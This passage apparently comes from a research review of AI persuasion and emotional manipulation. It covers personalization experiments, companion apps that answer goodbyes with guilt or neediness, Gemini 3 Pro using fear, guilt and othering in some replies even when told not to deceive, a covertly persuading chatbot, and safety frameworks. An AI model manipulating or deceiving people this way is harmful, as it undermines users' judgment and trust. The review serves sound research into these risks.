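Writing the appeal is the easiest step. Models told to arouse empathy and outrage about a petition broadly succeeded, and letters GPT-4 wrote as if from 2050 made parents more empathetic. Models may even appeal to emotion when nobody wants them to. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study at Google DeepMind in which a model giving relationship advice sometimes escalated the emotional content of the conversation, and the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this.

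The best evidence about adjusting to a person's replies comes from the *Levers* study, in which a second model predicted which draft reply would persuade the person most. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 2.32 points for open-source models but only 0.63 points for commercial models such as GPT-4o. The gain may be smaller for commercial models because their draft replies are so similar that choosing among them makes little difference. Because the second model's predictions were about opinions, a system could do well without detecting anyone's mood.

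### When would it count as a distinct capability?

A model that writes excellent messages for everyone will probably also write excellent messages for one person. To show that emotional targeting is a capability in its own right, researchers would need evidence that:

- a fitted emotional appeal persuades more than the same model's best untargeted appeal
- the gain from targeting varies across models separately from their general persuasiveness
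- developers can train or remove the ability to target without much effect on general persuasiveness.

To measure what fitting adds, researchers should compare a fitted emotional appeal with an untargeted one, and ideally also with one fitted to somebody else. An advantage over a dry list of facts could come from the emotion rather than the fit. If the appeal fitted to somebody else works just as well, the fit isn't what persuaded people.

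Existing rankings of models, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, can't show whether the gain from targeting varies separately from overall persuasiveness, because they describe each model's overall effect. Researchers would have to test each model with and without targeting and compare the gains. That would be expensive, because reliably detecting a one-point difference between two models' gains, on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, would take nearly 80,000 people. Adjusting for participants' starting opinions would reduce that number.

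There is more evidence on separate training. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At high settings it was warm, talked freely about itself and claimed to have feelings and experiences, while at low settings it was cold and formal. In a check with 297 people, this behavior rose steadily with the setting, and the text stayed about as coherent. So developers can adjust a model's emotional manner without obviously damaging the rest of the model. But each version had the same manner with everyone. A test of targeting would instead vary how closely the model fits its appeals to each person, and check that its untargeted persuasion stayed the same.

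### How much does personalization add?

Early studies suggested that personalizing messages makes them more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones. This held across several areas, including marketing and political appeals, in seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements matched their openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a taste for new ideas.

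However, people can rate an advertisement highly without changing their opinion. Some of Matz and colleagues' studies also asked how much people would pay or donate, but neither paper is strong evidence that personality matching changes political views.

Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions directly. They built a website that put a participant's demographic and political details into GPT-4's instructions, and GPT-4 immediately wrote a 200-word message for that person. Other participants got a message fitted to the wrong details, or the best message GPT-4 could write without any details. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message shifted opinions compared with a control group.

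| Issue | Correctly fitted | Wrongly fitted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the correctly fitted messages did no better than the untargeted ones, and on China and NATO they did reliably worse. Giving GPT-4 nine details about the reader instead of one made no clear difference. Wrongly fitted messages were only half as persuasive as untargeted ones. One possible reason is that GPT-4 replaced its best general arguments with ones it associated with a particular type of reader.

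Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The most convincing argument may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what different groups believe. Or it may have known what the average Democrat thinks, for example, but written something that seemed stereotyped to most Democrats. Better models could fix the last two problems, but if the same argument works best on everyone, no model can gain much by targeting.

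Matz and a coauthor, Jacob Teeny, objected that the experiment did not show AI to be bad at personalized persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model, one way of prompting it and one kind of personal data, and they expected future experiments to find advantages.

The *Levers* study found that personalization increased persuasion, but only very slightly. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. One gave the model the person's initial opinion and their written explanation of it. Another trained the model on earlier conversations labeled with the participants' opinions, explanations and background. The third used the same information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, these methods added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point in any experiment. By comparison,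 telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

This fits the smaller experiments. Argyle and colleagues found that a generic message did about as well as a personalized one, and the corrected results of Salvi and colleagues' debates show no reliable gain from giving GPT-4 personal details. Some other studies personalize messages without testing whether personalization helps. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, every persuasive message drew on the reader's profile, so the study had no untailored persuasive message for comparison.

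### Fitting the emotion instead

Researchers usually personalize messages by demographics and opinions because surveys can easily collect both. Moods are harder to measure, since they can change within an hour and people may not recognize their own.

Demographics are a poor guide to how someone feels about an issue. Two 45-year-old Democrats with the same education and income might both oppose a higher minimum wage, one because she is afraid her shop will close and the other because he resents the government telling businesses what to do. A model given only their demographics and opinions would have no basis for writing to them differently. Personality is a closer proxy, but knowing that someone is generally curious or anxious doesn't show how they feel about the minimum wage.

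The 0.43 points are therefore only indirect evidence about emotional targeting. The gain from targeting emotions could be larger if they are a better basis for choosing a message than party or age. It could also be smaller or negative, because emotions are harder to read and a wrong guess can make a message less persuasive. All three *Levers* methods could have picked up some emotion, since they used people's written explanations of their opinions, which can reveal anger or dread. They still added little persuasive power, though they did not single out those feelings.

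Some experiments from 2026 come closer to testing emotional targeting, but each leaves out part of it. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk about a charity with one of eight chatbots. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The chatbot's overall personality did not reliably affect decisions about donating, but it did affect how people felt. People who talked with pessimistic chatbots felt worse and trusted them less, yet tended to donate more. With about 45 people per chatbot, the experiment could easily have missed a meaningful difference. The researchers also didn't match the chatbot's style to the person.

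Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, looked for differences in how people respond to persuasion. GPT-5 argued with participants, who rated their belief again after each of its messages. Another model scored the messages for logic, emotion and appeals to authority. Emotional content had no clear overall link with persuasion in this experiment or in 750 debates from Salvi and colleagues' data. But participants fell into two groups. Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their belief, while 40 changed it a lot early on and then partly changed back. Participants were more likely to be in the second group when GPT-5's messages to them were more emotional.

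This is roughly what one would expect if emotion persuades some people and not others, a difference that targeting could exploit. But GPT-5 may have used more emotion with people who were already responding well. The groups are also defined by how much people's views moved, whereas a campaign would need to identify the responsive people before choosing what to say to them.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026) varied both personal fit and emotional tone in an experiment where 407 participants consulted an AI assistant in a fictional scenario about which they had no prior opinions. Tailoring the assistant's answers to the person's context made it less persuasive, and so did making it warmer, but doing both worked better than those two results would predict. Perhaps people find personal details intrusive when the assistant is cold, and find its warmth hollow when the answers aren't tailored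 to them. The warm, tailored assistant was not necessarily more persuasive than the plain one, because the positive interaction may only have cancelled out the two losses. People may also respond differently when they already have political opinions to defend.

### Could a long relationship change the result?

Most of these experiments involved a single message or conversation with a stranger. A chatbot that talks with someone every day could learn what frightens or angers them, notice when they are upset, and build trust before raising a political subject. This is the strongest reason to expect emotional targeting to matter more in future, and some evidence supports part of it.

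Companion chatbots can change what people do with a well-timed emotional message. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. Five, including Replika and Character.ai, answered an average of 37 percent of farewells with guilt, neediness, a tempting hint or some other pressure to stay. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

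The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people who had chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. When the AI gave an ordinary goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. They sent 3.6 when it hinted that it had more to say ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") and 0.93 when it sounded needy ("I exist solely for you"). Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra messages.

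These replies were adjusted to the user in a simple way, by responding to what the user had just done, but everyone in a group got the same words. They kept people talking without changing their opinions. They also did not depend on a long relationship, since the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. When the researchers showed the replies to new participants, the needy and coercive ones made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a political chatbot that used such replies could lose its audience.

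In their main trial, Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk with a version of the Llama model every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions made people feel 10 points better understood on a 100-point scale than the colder versions did, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Moderate warmth had the largest effects, and the most intense version put people off.

Giving the model memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, even though people clearly noticed it. People also thought the warmer versions knew more about them, even when those versions had no memory. So a warm manner can create some of the feeling of a personal relationship without any targeting. That feeling may not last, since the warm versions' lead in ratings of how engaging they were fell from 11 points to 4 over the month. The published results cover attachment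 and wellbeing, so they don't show whether attached users were easier to persuade.

Memory had mixed effects in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment too. For five days, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice. The chatbot either had a memory of earlier sessions, had a summary of the person's survey answers, or had no information about them. Neither form of personalization made people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions. After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. The version with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, so this effect probably came from its instructions to be personal.

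Some results pointed the other way. Over time, people revealed more about themselves to the chatbot with a memory, and afterwards they accepted more of its plausible suggestions. A system built for emotional targeting could use those disclosures. But all the chatbots in the main experiment had instructions to avoid escalating emotions, so the experiment is a poor guide to the effects of a chatbot built to escalate them.

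In the voice conversations studied in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), the AI nearly always flattered or accommodated people. This affected how they experienced the conversation but not whether they changed their minds. A chatbot that reads a user's mood from their voice might therefore become more pleasant to talk to without becoming more persuasive.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against a slow build-up of influence. Some of its 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. However, the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and the experiment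 did not test emotional targeting. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if an AI companion knew a user was worried about losing their job and chose that evening to bring up the minimum wage.

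## Should emotional manipulation be evaluated separately from persuasion?

Most experiments so far measured how much a message changed people's opinions, but a message that deceives and frightens people can change their opinions as much as one that informs them. Suppose a chatbot persuades two café owners to oppose a $15 minimum wage. It gives one accurate figures for what the increase would add to her payroll. It tells the other, falsely, that half the cafés in the next town closed after a similar increase and that hers will be next. Both owners shift 10 points. The first could explain her reasons and would probably reconsider if she found that she could raise her prices, whereas the second changed her mind because a false claim frightened her.

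Many people would object to the second conversation even if it had failed to persuade her. That is a good reason to evaluate manipulation (influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgment) as well as persuasion. The case for a separate measure of *emotional* manipulation is less clear, because emotional appeals can be honest and manipulation can work without emotion.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

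*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to make their own decision.

Manipulation can bypass reason or counter it. A chatbot that always lists the same candidate first may bypass reason, because voters don't notice that the order affects them. An advertisement counters reason if it stirs a feeling that overrides what the viewer believes on reflection. A voter might know that crime is falling and still vote out of fear of it.

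El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulating someone into quitting smoking may do them good, but it still interferes with their judgment. Rational persuasion can also lead to harm, as when someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it.

They admit that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid evidence for exercise and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

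### Is emotion the problem?

El-Sayed and colleagues count stirring up negative emotions as a manipulative strategy, alongside threats, scapegoating and gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality). They put these strategies in their highest risk group, together with deception.

The obvious objection is that a negative emotion is often the right response to the facts. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people in a burning house, who are justified in feeling fear. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, and they define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers, which leaves room for honest warnings.

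Manipulation can also be unemotional. The information prompt in the *Levers* study led models to make many false claims, although it did not ask for emotional appeals. The table shows how the two distinctions combine.

| | Supports the person's judgment | Undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | A true account of a family who can't pay the rent on $290 a week | A false warning that a café will close unless its owner votes no |
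| Unemotional | An accurate summary of research on wages and jobs | An invented unemployment figure in a neutral tone |

Supporters of a separate evaluation can reply that checking facts isn't enough, because a persuader can choose when to raise a real danger and how hard to press it. A chatbot might describe eviction to an anxious tenant at two in the morning, in more and more detail, and then ask for a signature. Even if every sentence were true, the tenant might sign something they would have refused when calmer.

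A skeptic can answer that the problem in that case is the pressure and the timing. A tenant who felt nothing when reading about an eviction would not have understood it better, and Damasio's patients show how badly people can decide without feelings to guide them. Evaluators who treated sadness itself as a warning sign would penalize the honest account of the family and pass the invented unemployment figure.

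The skeptic is right that emotion doesn't define manipulation, but AI complicates the question because a chatbot can claim to have feelings. A canvasser who says "I was heartbroken" may be telling the truth. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no emotions, so a chatbot that says the same thing misleads people about what they are talking to, even if its facts about rent are correct.

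Their definition also makes some reasoned appeals hard to classify. Hackenburg and colleagues could not rule out that people treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If so, a chatbot that makes many claims to make its case look strong is exploiting a mental shortcut, and might count as manipulative even if all the claims are true. A defender could reply that true claims give people something to check and argue with.

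### Counting tactics separately from their success

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured process and outcome separately. Their process measure, propensity, is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and their outcome measure, efficacy, is how much people's beliefs and actions change. They ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India.

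Each experiment covered public policy, personal finance or health. In the policy experiments, people rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100. They then either talked with the AI for at least five turns or read six cards that argued for one side. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate some of a bonus, worth $3 in the United States, to a fictitious civic group. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments they chose between two made-up supplements.

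The AI always had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose the policy. In some conversations, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the rest, they told it not to deceive anyone or make anything up.

A second language model then checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appealing to fear
- appealing to guilt
- "othering", or maligning a group of people
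- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- making false promises
- pressing people to conform
- inventing urgency or scarcity.

The AI used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it was not, so giving the model a goal was sometimes enough to produce manipulation. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common tactics.

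More manipulation did not bring more success on policy. Both versions of the AI did better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting signatures, but their results did not differ reliably from each other. Neither version reliably changed whether people donated. The instructions to manipulate had more effect in the other areas, where they strengthened more people's existing preferences in finance and led more people to switch supplements in health.

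The policy result doesn't show that manipulation is useless. At those rates, a person in a five-turn conversation would get about 1.5 manipulative replies from the instructed AI and about 0.5 from the other, which is not a large difference. Each group also had only about 1,100 people, so the experiments could have missed an effect of a few percentage points. The researchers did not test an AI that was open about its goal, which would have been the best comparison for judging what manipulation adds to honest argument.

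The results for individual tactics are more surprising. When the AI appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or act as it wanted. When it maligned a group or made people doubt their surroundings, they were more likely to change their beliefs. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for the number of tactics and outcomes they examined. Maligning a group can also make people angry or disgusted, so the results don't show that emotional tactics failed and unemotional ones worked.

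Success also depended on the subject and the country. The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, though this may be partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to take the actions they were offered. A developer that tested a model only on British voters might therefore learn little about how it would affect Indian voters.

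### Emotional wording and bad arguments

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics but did not measure whether people reasoned worse because of them. Chen, Greschner and colleagues came closer to measuring this by testing whether emotional wording makes it harder to spot a fallacy.

The researchers took 200 short, fallacious arguments from educational websites. The five types of fallacy included attacking the person instead of the argument and assuming that something is good because it is popular. Four language models then produced 800 versions that were more emotional by adding a personal story, a vivid image or loaded words. For example, one argument was that ferrets must be wonderful pets because more and more people are keeping them. A model added a sentence about the joy of watching them play.

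Three people read each argument and chose the type of fallacy, or "none", then named the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing the argument was. They judged 91 percent of the original arguments to be fallacious, compared with 86 percent of the emotional versions. Their F1 score for identifying the type of fallacy fell from 0.56 on the originals to an average of 0.48 on the emotional versions, a drop of 14.5 percent. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed fallacies and wrong labels.

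Yet the emotional versions seemed only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. If that result is right, an emotional style can impair people's judgment while hardly affecting how persuasive they find a message, and an evaluation that measured only persuasion would miss the harm.

Loaded words did the most damage with three of the four models, although they added the least text. They are scattered through the faulty argument, whereas a story or an image usually leaves it intact and easy to find.

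Which emotion readers felt seemed to matter a great deal. Those who felt fear scored 0.28 at identifying fallacies and those who felt sadness scored 0.34, compared with 0.44 for those who felt no emotion. Readers who felt enjoyment scored 0.53, and those who felt anger, the emotion most often blamed for bad political judgment, scored 0.50. Readers found arguments more convincing than average when they felt fear, sadness or enjoyment. When they felt anger or disgust, they found arguments less convincing than when they felt no emotion.

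These differences between emotions are weaker evidence than the overall drop, because the researchers could not assign what people felt. Someone may feel afraid because they have accepted a bad argument about a danger, in which case the fear didn't cause the mistake. Also, only about half of the responses named any emotion, and fear was the rarest.

The evidence for the overall drop has weaknesses too. In an earlier check, the models kept the original fallacy in only 89 percent of the arguments they rewrote. Chen and colleagues then chose the models and methods that preserved it best, but some answers marked wrong may still have been correct for the rewritten argument. And because every argument was fallacious, the experiment can't show whether emotional wording makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones or just less inclined to call anything a fallacy. The arguments were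 also much simpler than most political ones.

### How developers and governments classify the risk

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for before releasing a model. They disagree about whether those capabilities should include persuasion or manipulation.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to cause severe additional harm. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and runs "early warning" tests to judge how close a model is to it. The manipulation results the company published for Gemini 3 Pro came from Akbulut and colleagues' method. Researchers count appeals to fear and guilt separately, but the threshold depends on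 how much a model changes people's beliefs and behavior and how much harm results.

OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its framework for assessing AI risks. Under the first version, a model would have reached the highest risk level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas of capability that could cause severe harm, and persuasion is not one of them. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Because the framework has no persuasion test, it has no score for emotional tactics either.

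OpenAI explained that the risks of persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and thought persuasion should at least remain a subject of research, though he accepted that many of the risks need a society-wide response. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a social and regulatory issue.

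OpenAI's position has some merit. A persuasive chatbot does harm more slowly than a biological weapon, and most of the opinion change in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had faded within months. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about speed, but concludes only that manipulation doesn't justify very costly security measures, and still tests for it. Even a temporary change in opinion could matter if it lasts until election day.

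Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research, but not for persuasion. It discusses manipulation mainly as something a developer should show its models are not inclined to do, as part of the case that they won't commit sabotage. Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework in response to a California law on AI transparency. Anthropic's summary of its commitments lists harmful manipulation among the risks this framework assesses, as a single category with no separate entry for emotional tactics.

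The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where most of the researchers on the petition experiments work, has taken a different approach and measured emotion directly. Hackenburg and colleagues asked every participant about seven psychological effects, including emotional ones, whichever strategy the model had used. This can show whether a model stirs feelings even when it was instructed to do something else. The ratings separate emotion from information, but they don't show whether the feelings fitted the facts or made people reason worse, so they don't distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

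The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices. The proposed wording quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues covers "subliminal" techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, but it does not mention emotion. Akbulut and colleagues note that Article 5 of the final act applies only when the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. That may be hard to prove in politics, because a voter who switches parties out of fear has not obviously been harmed.

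Developers of the most capable models can also sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025). The code is a guide to showing compliance with the act, but following it is not conclusive proof. Signatories must identify the large-scale risks that their models pose. One company framework published by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists four main risks: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

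Akbulut and colleagues read both the act and the code as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue for also measuring lesser harms and manipulative tactics, because researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on participants, small harms to many individuals can add up to a large harm to society, and a developer can observe a model's tactics before releasing it.

### The case for and against a separate emotional measure

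The best argument for measuring emotional tactics separately is that a model's total persuasive effect doesn't show which tactics produced it. Two models might each shift opinions by 10 points, one by explaining a policy and the other by frightening people about it. Poungpeth and colleagues found that Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11 percentage points more often than the models did on average, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied more heavily on logic and evidence. If fear makes bad arguments harder to spot, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest, regulators would want to know which models use it.

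A separate measure would also be useful if emotional tactics became more effective. Tailoring emotional appeals to individuals has not yet been shown to make them much more persuasive, but a record of how often models use this tactic would give developers some warning.

Evaluating emotional manipulation separately is difficult in practice. Poungpeth and colleagues had two experts label persuasive techniques in the same 53 AI replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.85 when common techniques counted for more, but 0.60 when every technique counted equally, so the rarer ones were harder to label. Readers agreed much less about their feelings in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where agreement about which emotion an argument made them feel ranged from about zero to 0.14. Evaluators can therefore count emotional language fairly reliably, but they can't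 assume that readers feel the emotions it seems designed to arouse.

The main argument against a separate evaluation is that a score for emotion could mislead people about which models are safe. Developers could get a low score by training a model to sound neutral without making it any more honest. This training might even make the model less accurate, as happened with GPT-4o when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to persuade with facts. The score would also penalize chatbots for telling true stories about people who have suffered.

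This is a strong argument against using emotionality as a measure of manipulation, but not against recording it. Evaluators could score emotional tactics alongside the accuracy of a model's claims, and ask whether each feeling is proportionate to the facts. The honest account of the family who can't pay the rent would then score high for emotion and low for manipulation, while the invented unemployment figure would score low for emotion and high for manipulation.

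## How much of the measured effect would survive outside a survey?

If AI is more persuasive than champion debaters, it should be changing opinions in real elections by now. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for signs of this and finds none. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because campaigns have barely started using AI. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that American campaigns were still experimenting with AI texting, sometimes to persuade voters and sometimes just to hear from them. If these texts changed a few thousand people's minds, the effect would be hard to notice.

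Still, there are good reasons to expect much smaller effects in real life. In nearly all the experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation, measured their opinions as soon as it ended, and used a persuader that no political opponent had attacked.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided political influence into two steps. People first have to receive a message, which means coming across it and paying attention, and then accept it. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure the second step. If a conversation persuades 1 in 10 people who have it, but only 1 in 100 people agree to have it, a campaign has to contact 1,000 people to persuade one.

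*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated what both steps would cost. It began with two experiments on about 10,400 people. In the first, people either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower college fees for illegal immigrants or watched a three-minute video of a teacher whose undocumented students could not afford college. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements on three issues, and the chatbot had no consistent advantage.

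The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect would survive if people saw it as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14 percent, and the lowest was 1 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which reduces the 5-point effect to 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 views. At 5 cents a view, that comes to $100 per persuaded voter.

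To price the chatbot, they tried recruiting people in three ways and assumed that each conversation would have the full 5-point effect.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
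| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot's estimated cost per persuaded voter is lower only because Chen and colleagues assumed that the advertisement would lose 99 percent of its effect outside a survey and that the chatbot would lose none. A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a view of the advertisement, and the two were about equally persuasive in the experiments. If the advertisement instead kept 14 percent of its effect, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would cost roughly 7 to 10 times as much.

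It is fair to treat advertisements and chatbot conversations somewhat differently, because people can look away from an advertisement but can't easily hold a conversation without reading any of it. Chen and colleagues also had reasons for their low figure, since real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate them. But they acknowledge that the chatbot's estimated effect may be too high, because people they recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with it than paid survey participants.

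Better models don't change this calculation much. In 2026 experiments by some of the same researchers, chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as a human video, far less than 48 times. The "persuaded voters" are also people who came to support a policy, many of whom would probably vote the same way as before.

A campaign would also struggle to find enough people to talk to. The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. The survey site had about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 persuaded voters.

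### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, who worked on both the *Levers* study and the debater experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that researchers have concentrated on how persuasive messages are, when how many people see them matters more. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones.

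Suppose a typical post reaches 10,000 people and changes the minds of 1 in 100, or 100 people in total. A brilliant post that is three times as persuasive would change 300 minds with the same audience. A typical post that reached a million people would change 10,000. (These figures are invented, and the last is probably generous, because a post that spreads widely may mostly reach people who already agree with it.)

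Conversations with AI are a partial exception to Tappin's argument. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, they were several times as persuasive as typical political advertisements. But if fewer than 1 in 100 people who see an invitation have a real conversation, the conversation has to be more than 100 times as persuasive as an ordinary advertisement to make up for the smaller audience.

The debater experiments are a poor guide to how many minds AI would change in a campaign. The AI was a little less than twice as persuasive as the professional canvassers. If only half as many people were willing to talk to it, it would change slightly fewer minds than the canvassers did.

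### Does emotion win attention?

If reach matters this much, emotion could help a campaign even if it persuades each reader no better than a list of facts. An angry post that people share may change more minds than a sober one they scroll past. This is probably the best remaining argument for Westen's advice.

The best-known evidence comes from *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), in which William Brady and colleagues analyzed more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that combined emotion with moral judgment, such as "hate", was associated with about 20 percent more retweets.

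Later research has been less clear. Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn's *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021) tested the idea on several sets of tweets. Counting moral-emotional words predicted retweets no better than a deliberately absurd model that counted the letters X, Y and Z. This shows how easily a meaningless pattern can look important in a huge dataset, though it doesn't show that moral outrage has no effect. Brady and Jay Van Bavel responded with a meta-analysis of 27 studies, which still linked each moral-emotional word to more sharing, but the increase was a little over a tenth instead of a fifth.

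Even a reliable correlation between emotional words and sharing would leave it uncertain whether the words cause the sharing. People may use words like "hate" when something shocking has happened, and others may share the tweet because of the event. Experiments can avoid this problem by changing the wording while keeping the subject the same.

In *Notes on attention*, Coppock (2025) reviews some of these experiments and concludes that researchers still know little about what makes people pay attention to political messages. In one, headlines that emphasized conflict or used clickbait drew more attention from people who were highly engaged with the news, but less from people who were not. In another, sensational posts in an artificial social media feed made people linger but did not make them more likely to engage. Coppock doubts the finding about engagement, because the researchers measured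 it only among people who had already stopped to look.

Campaigns that want to change minds often most need to reach people who don't follow politics closely, and the result about headlines suggests that a headline expressing anger may drive those people away. Brady and colleagues also found that moral-emotional tweets spread more within liberal and conservative networks than between them. That would make outrage more useful for mobilizing supporters than for persuading opponents. This fits Vlasceanu and colleagues' finding that negative emotion made people more willing to share climate information.

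This doesn't help explain why AI did better than the debaters, since nobody in those conversations had to attract an audience. But a campaign could use an emotional advertisement to get people to open a chat with a bot that argues with facts. If a more moving advertisement doubled the response to Chen and colleagues' unpaid invitation, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to about $37. How much such an advertisement would help is unknown.

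### How long the effects last

A campaign also needs opinions to stay changed until election day. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If a conversation shifted someone's opinion by 10 points in early October, about 4 points would remain in early November.

Chen and colleagues' follow-up after five weeks gave a similar result, with 5 of the original 13 percentage points remaining. On their five-point opinion scale, more than half of the effect remained (0.21, down from 0.36). Some people probably slipped back from supporting the policy to being neutral, which counts as a complete loss in the first measure and a partial one in the second. The video's effect faded at the same rate as the chatbot's.

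The longest follow-up comes from the debater experiments. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the issues a second time, typically 10 months after the conversation. The table shows the effect on these people's opinions, in points.

| Persuader | Immediately | After 5 to 10 months | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
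| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
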